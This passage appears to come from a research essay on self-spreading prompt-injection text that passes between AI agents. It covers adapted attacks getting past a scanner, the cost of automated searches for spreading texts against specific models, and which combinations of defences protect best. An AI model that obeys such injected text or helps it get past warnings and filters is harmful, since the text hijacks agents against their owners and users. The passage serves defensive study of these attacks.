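The main objection to these results is that most come from attacks not designed to beat the defence. Adapting an attack can make a large difference, as when adapted versions of AgentWorm got past the scanner in Hermes Agent. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* reports that OpenAI had to retrain the model behind its browser agent after its own testing found a new class of attack.

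Adapting an attack can also be cheap. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, finding a text that spread on GPT-OSS-120B cost $1.71 in calls to that model, and finding one for GPT-5.6 Luna cost $199. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the cost of the model that ran the search. Even so, a $199 search would deter a prankster more than a criminal who expected to steal thousands of dollars.

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage against self-copying text, because it has to ask for copies and because defenders can easily revise a warning. Their failed search against warned agents supports this, but it covered only 150 texts, which may be too few. The search against GPT-5.6 Luna also looked unpromising at first. After about 570 test runs, roughly 10% of recent runs were reaching a second hop, and the rate then stayed near zero for about another 1,500 runs before it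 began to rise. The two searches counted attempts differently, so they can't be compared directly, but someone who had stopped the Luna search halfway could easily have concluded that Luna was safe.

Persuasion doesn't work on a sandbox that blocks saving files or an email filter that blocks unapproved addresses. Attackers would have to find a flaw in the software or a route that the owner had left open. But these limits get in the way of useful work, which gives owners a reason to switch them off.

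Combining defences helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two defences each stop 90% of copies independently, only 1% get through. But the warning and the memory filter both depend on recognising an outsider's instruction, so a text that gets past one may well get past the other. Combining either of them with a limit on what the agent can send would probably protect the agent better than using the two together.
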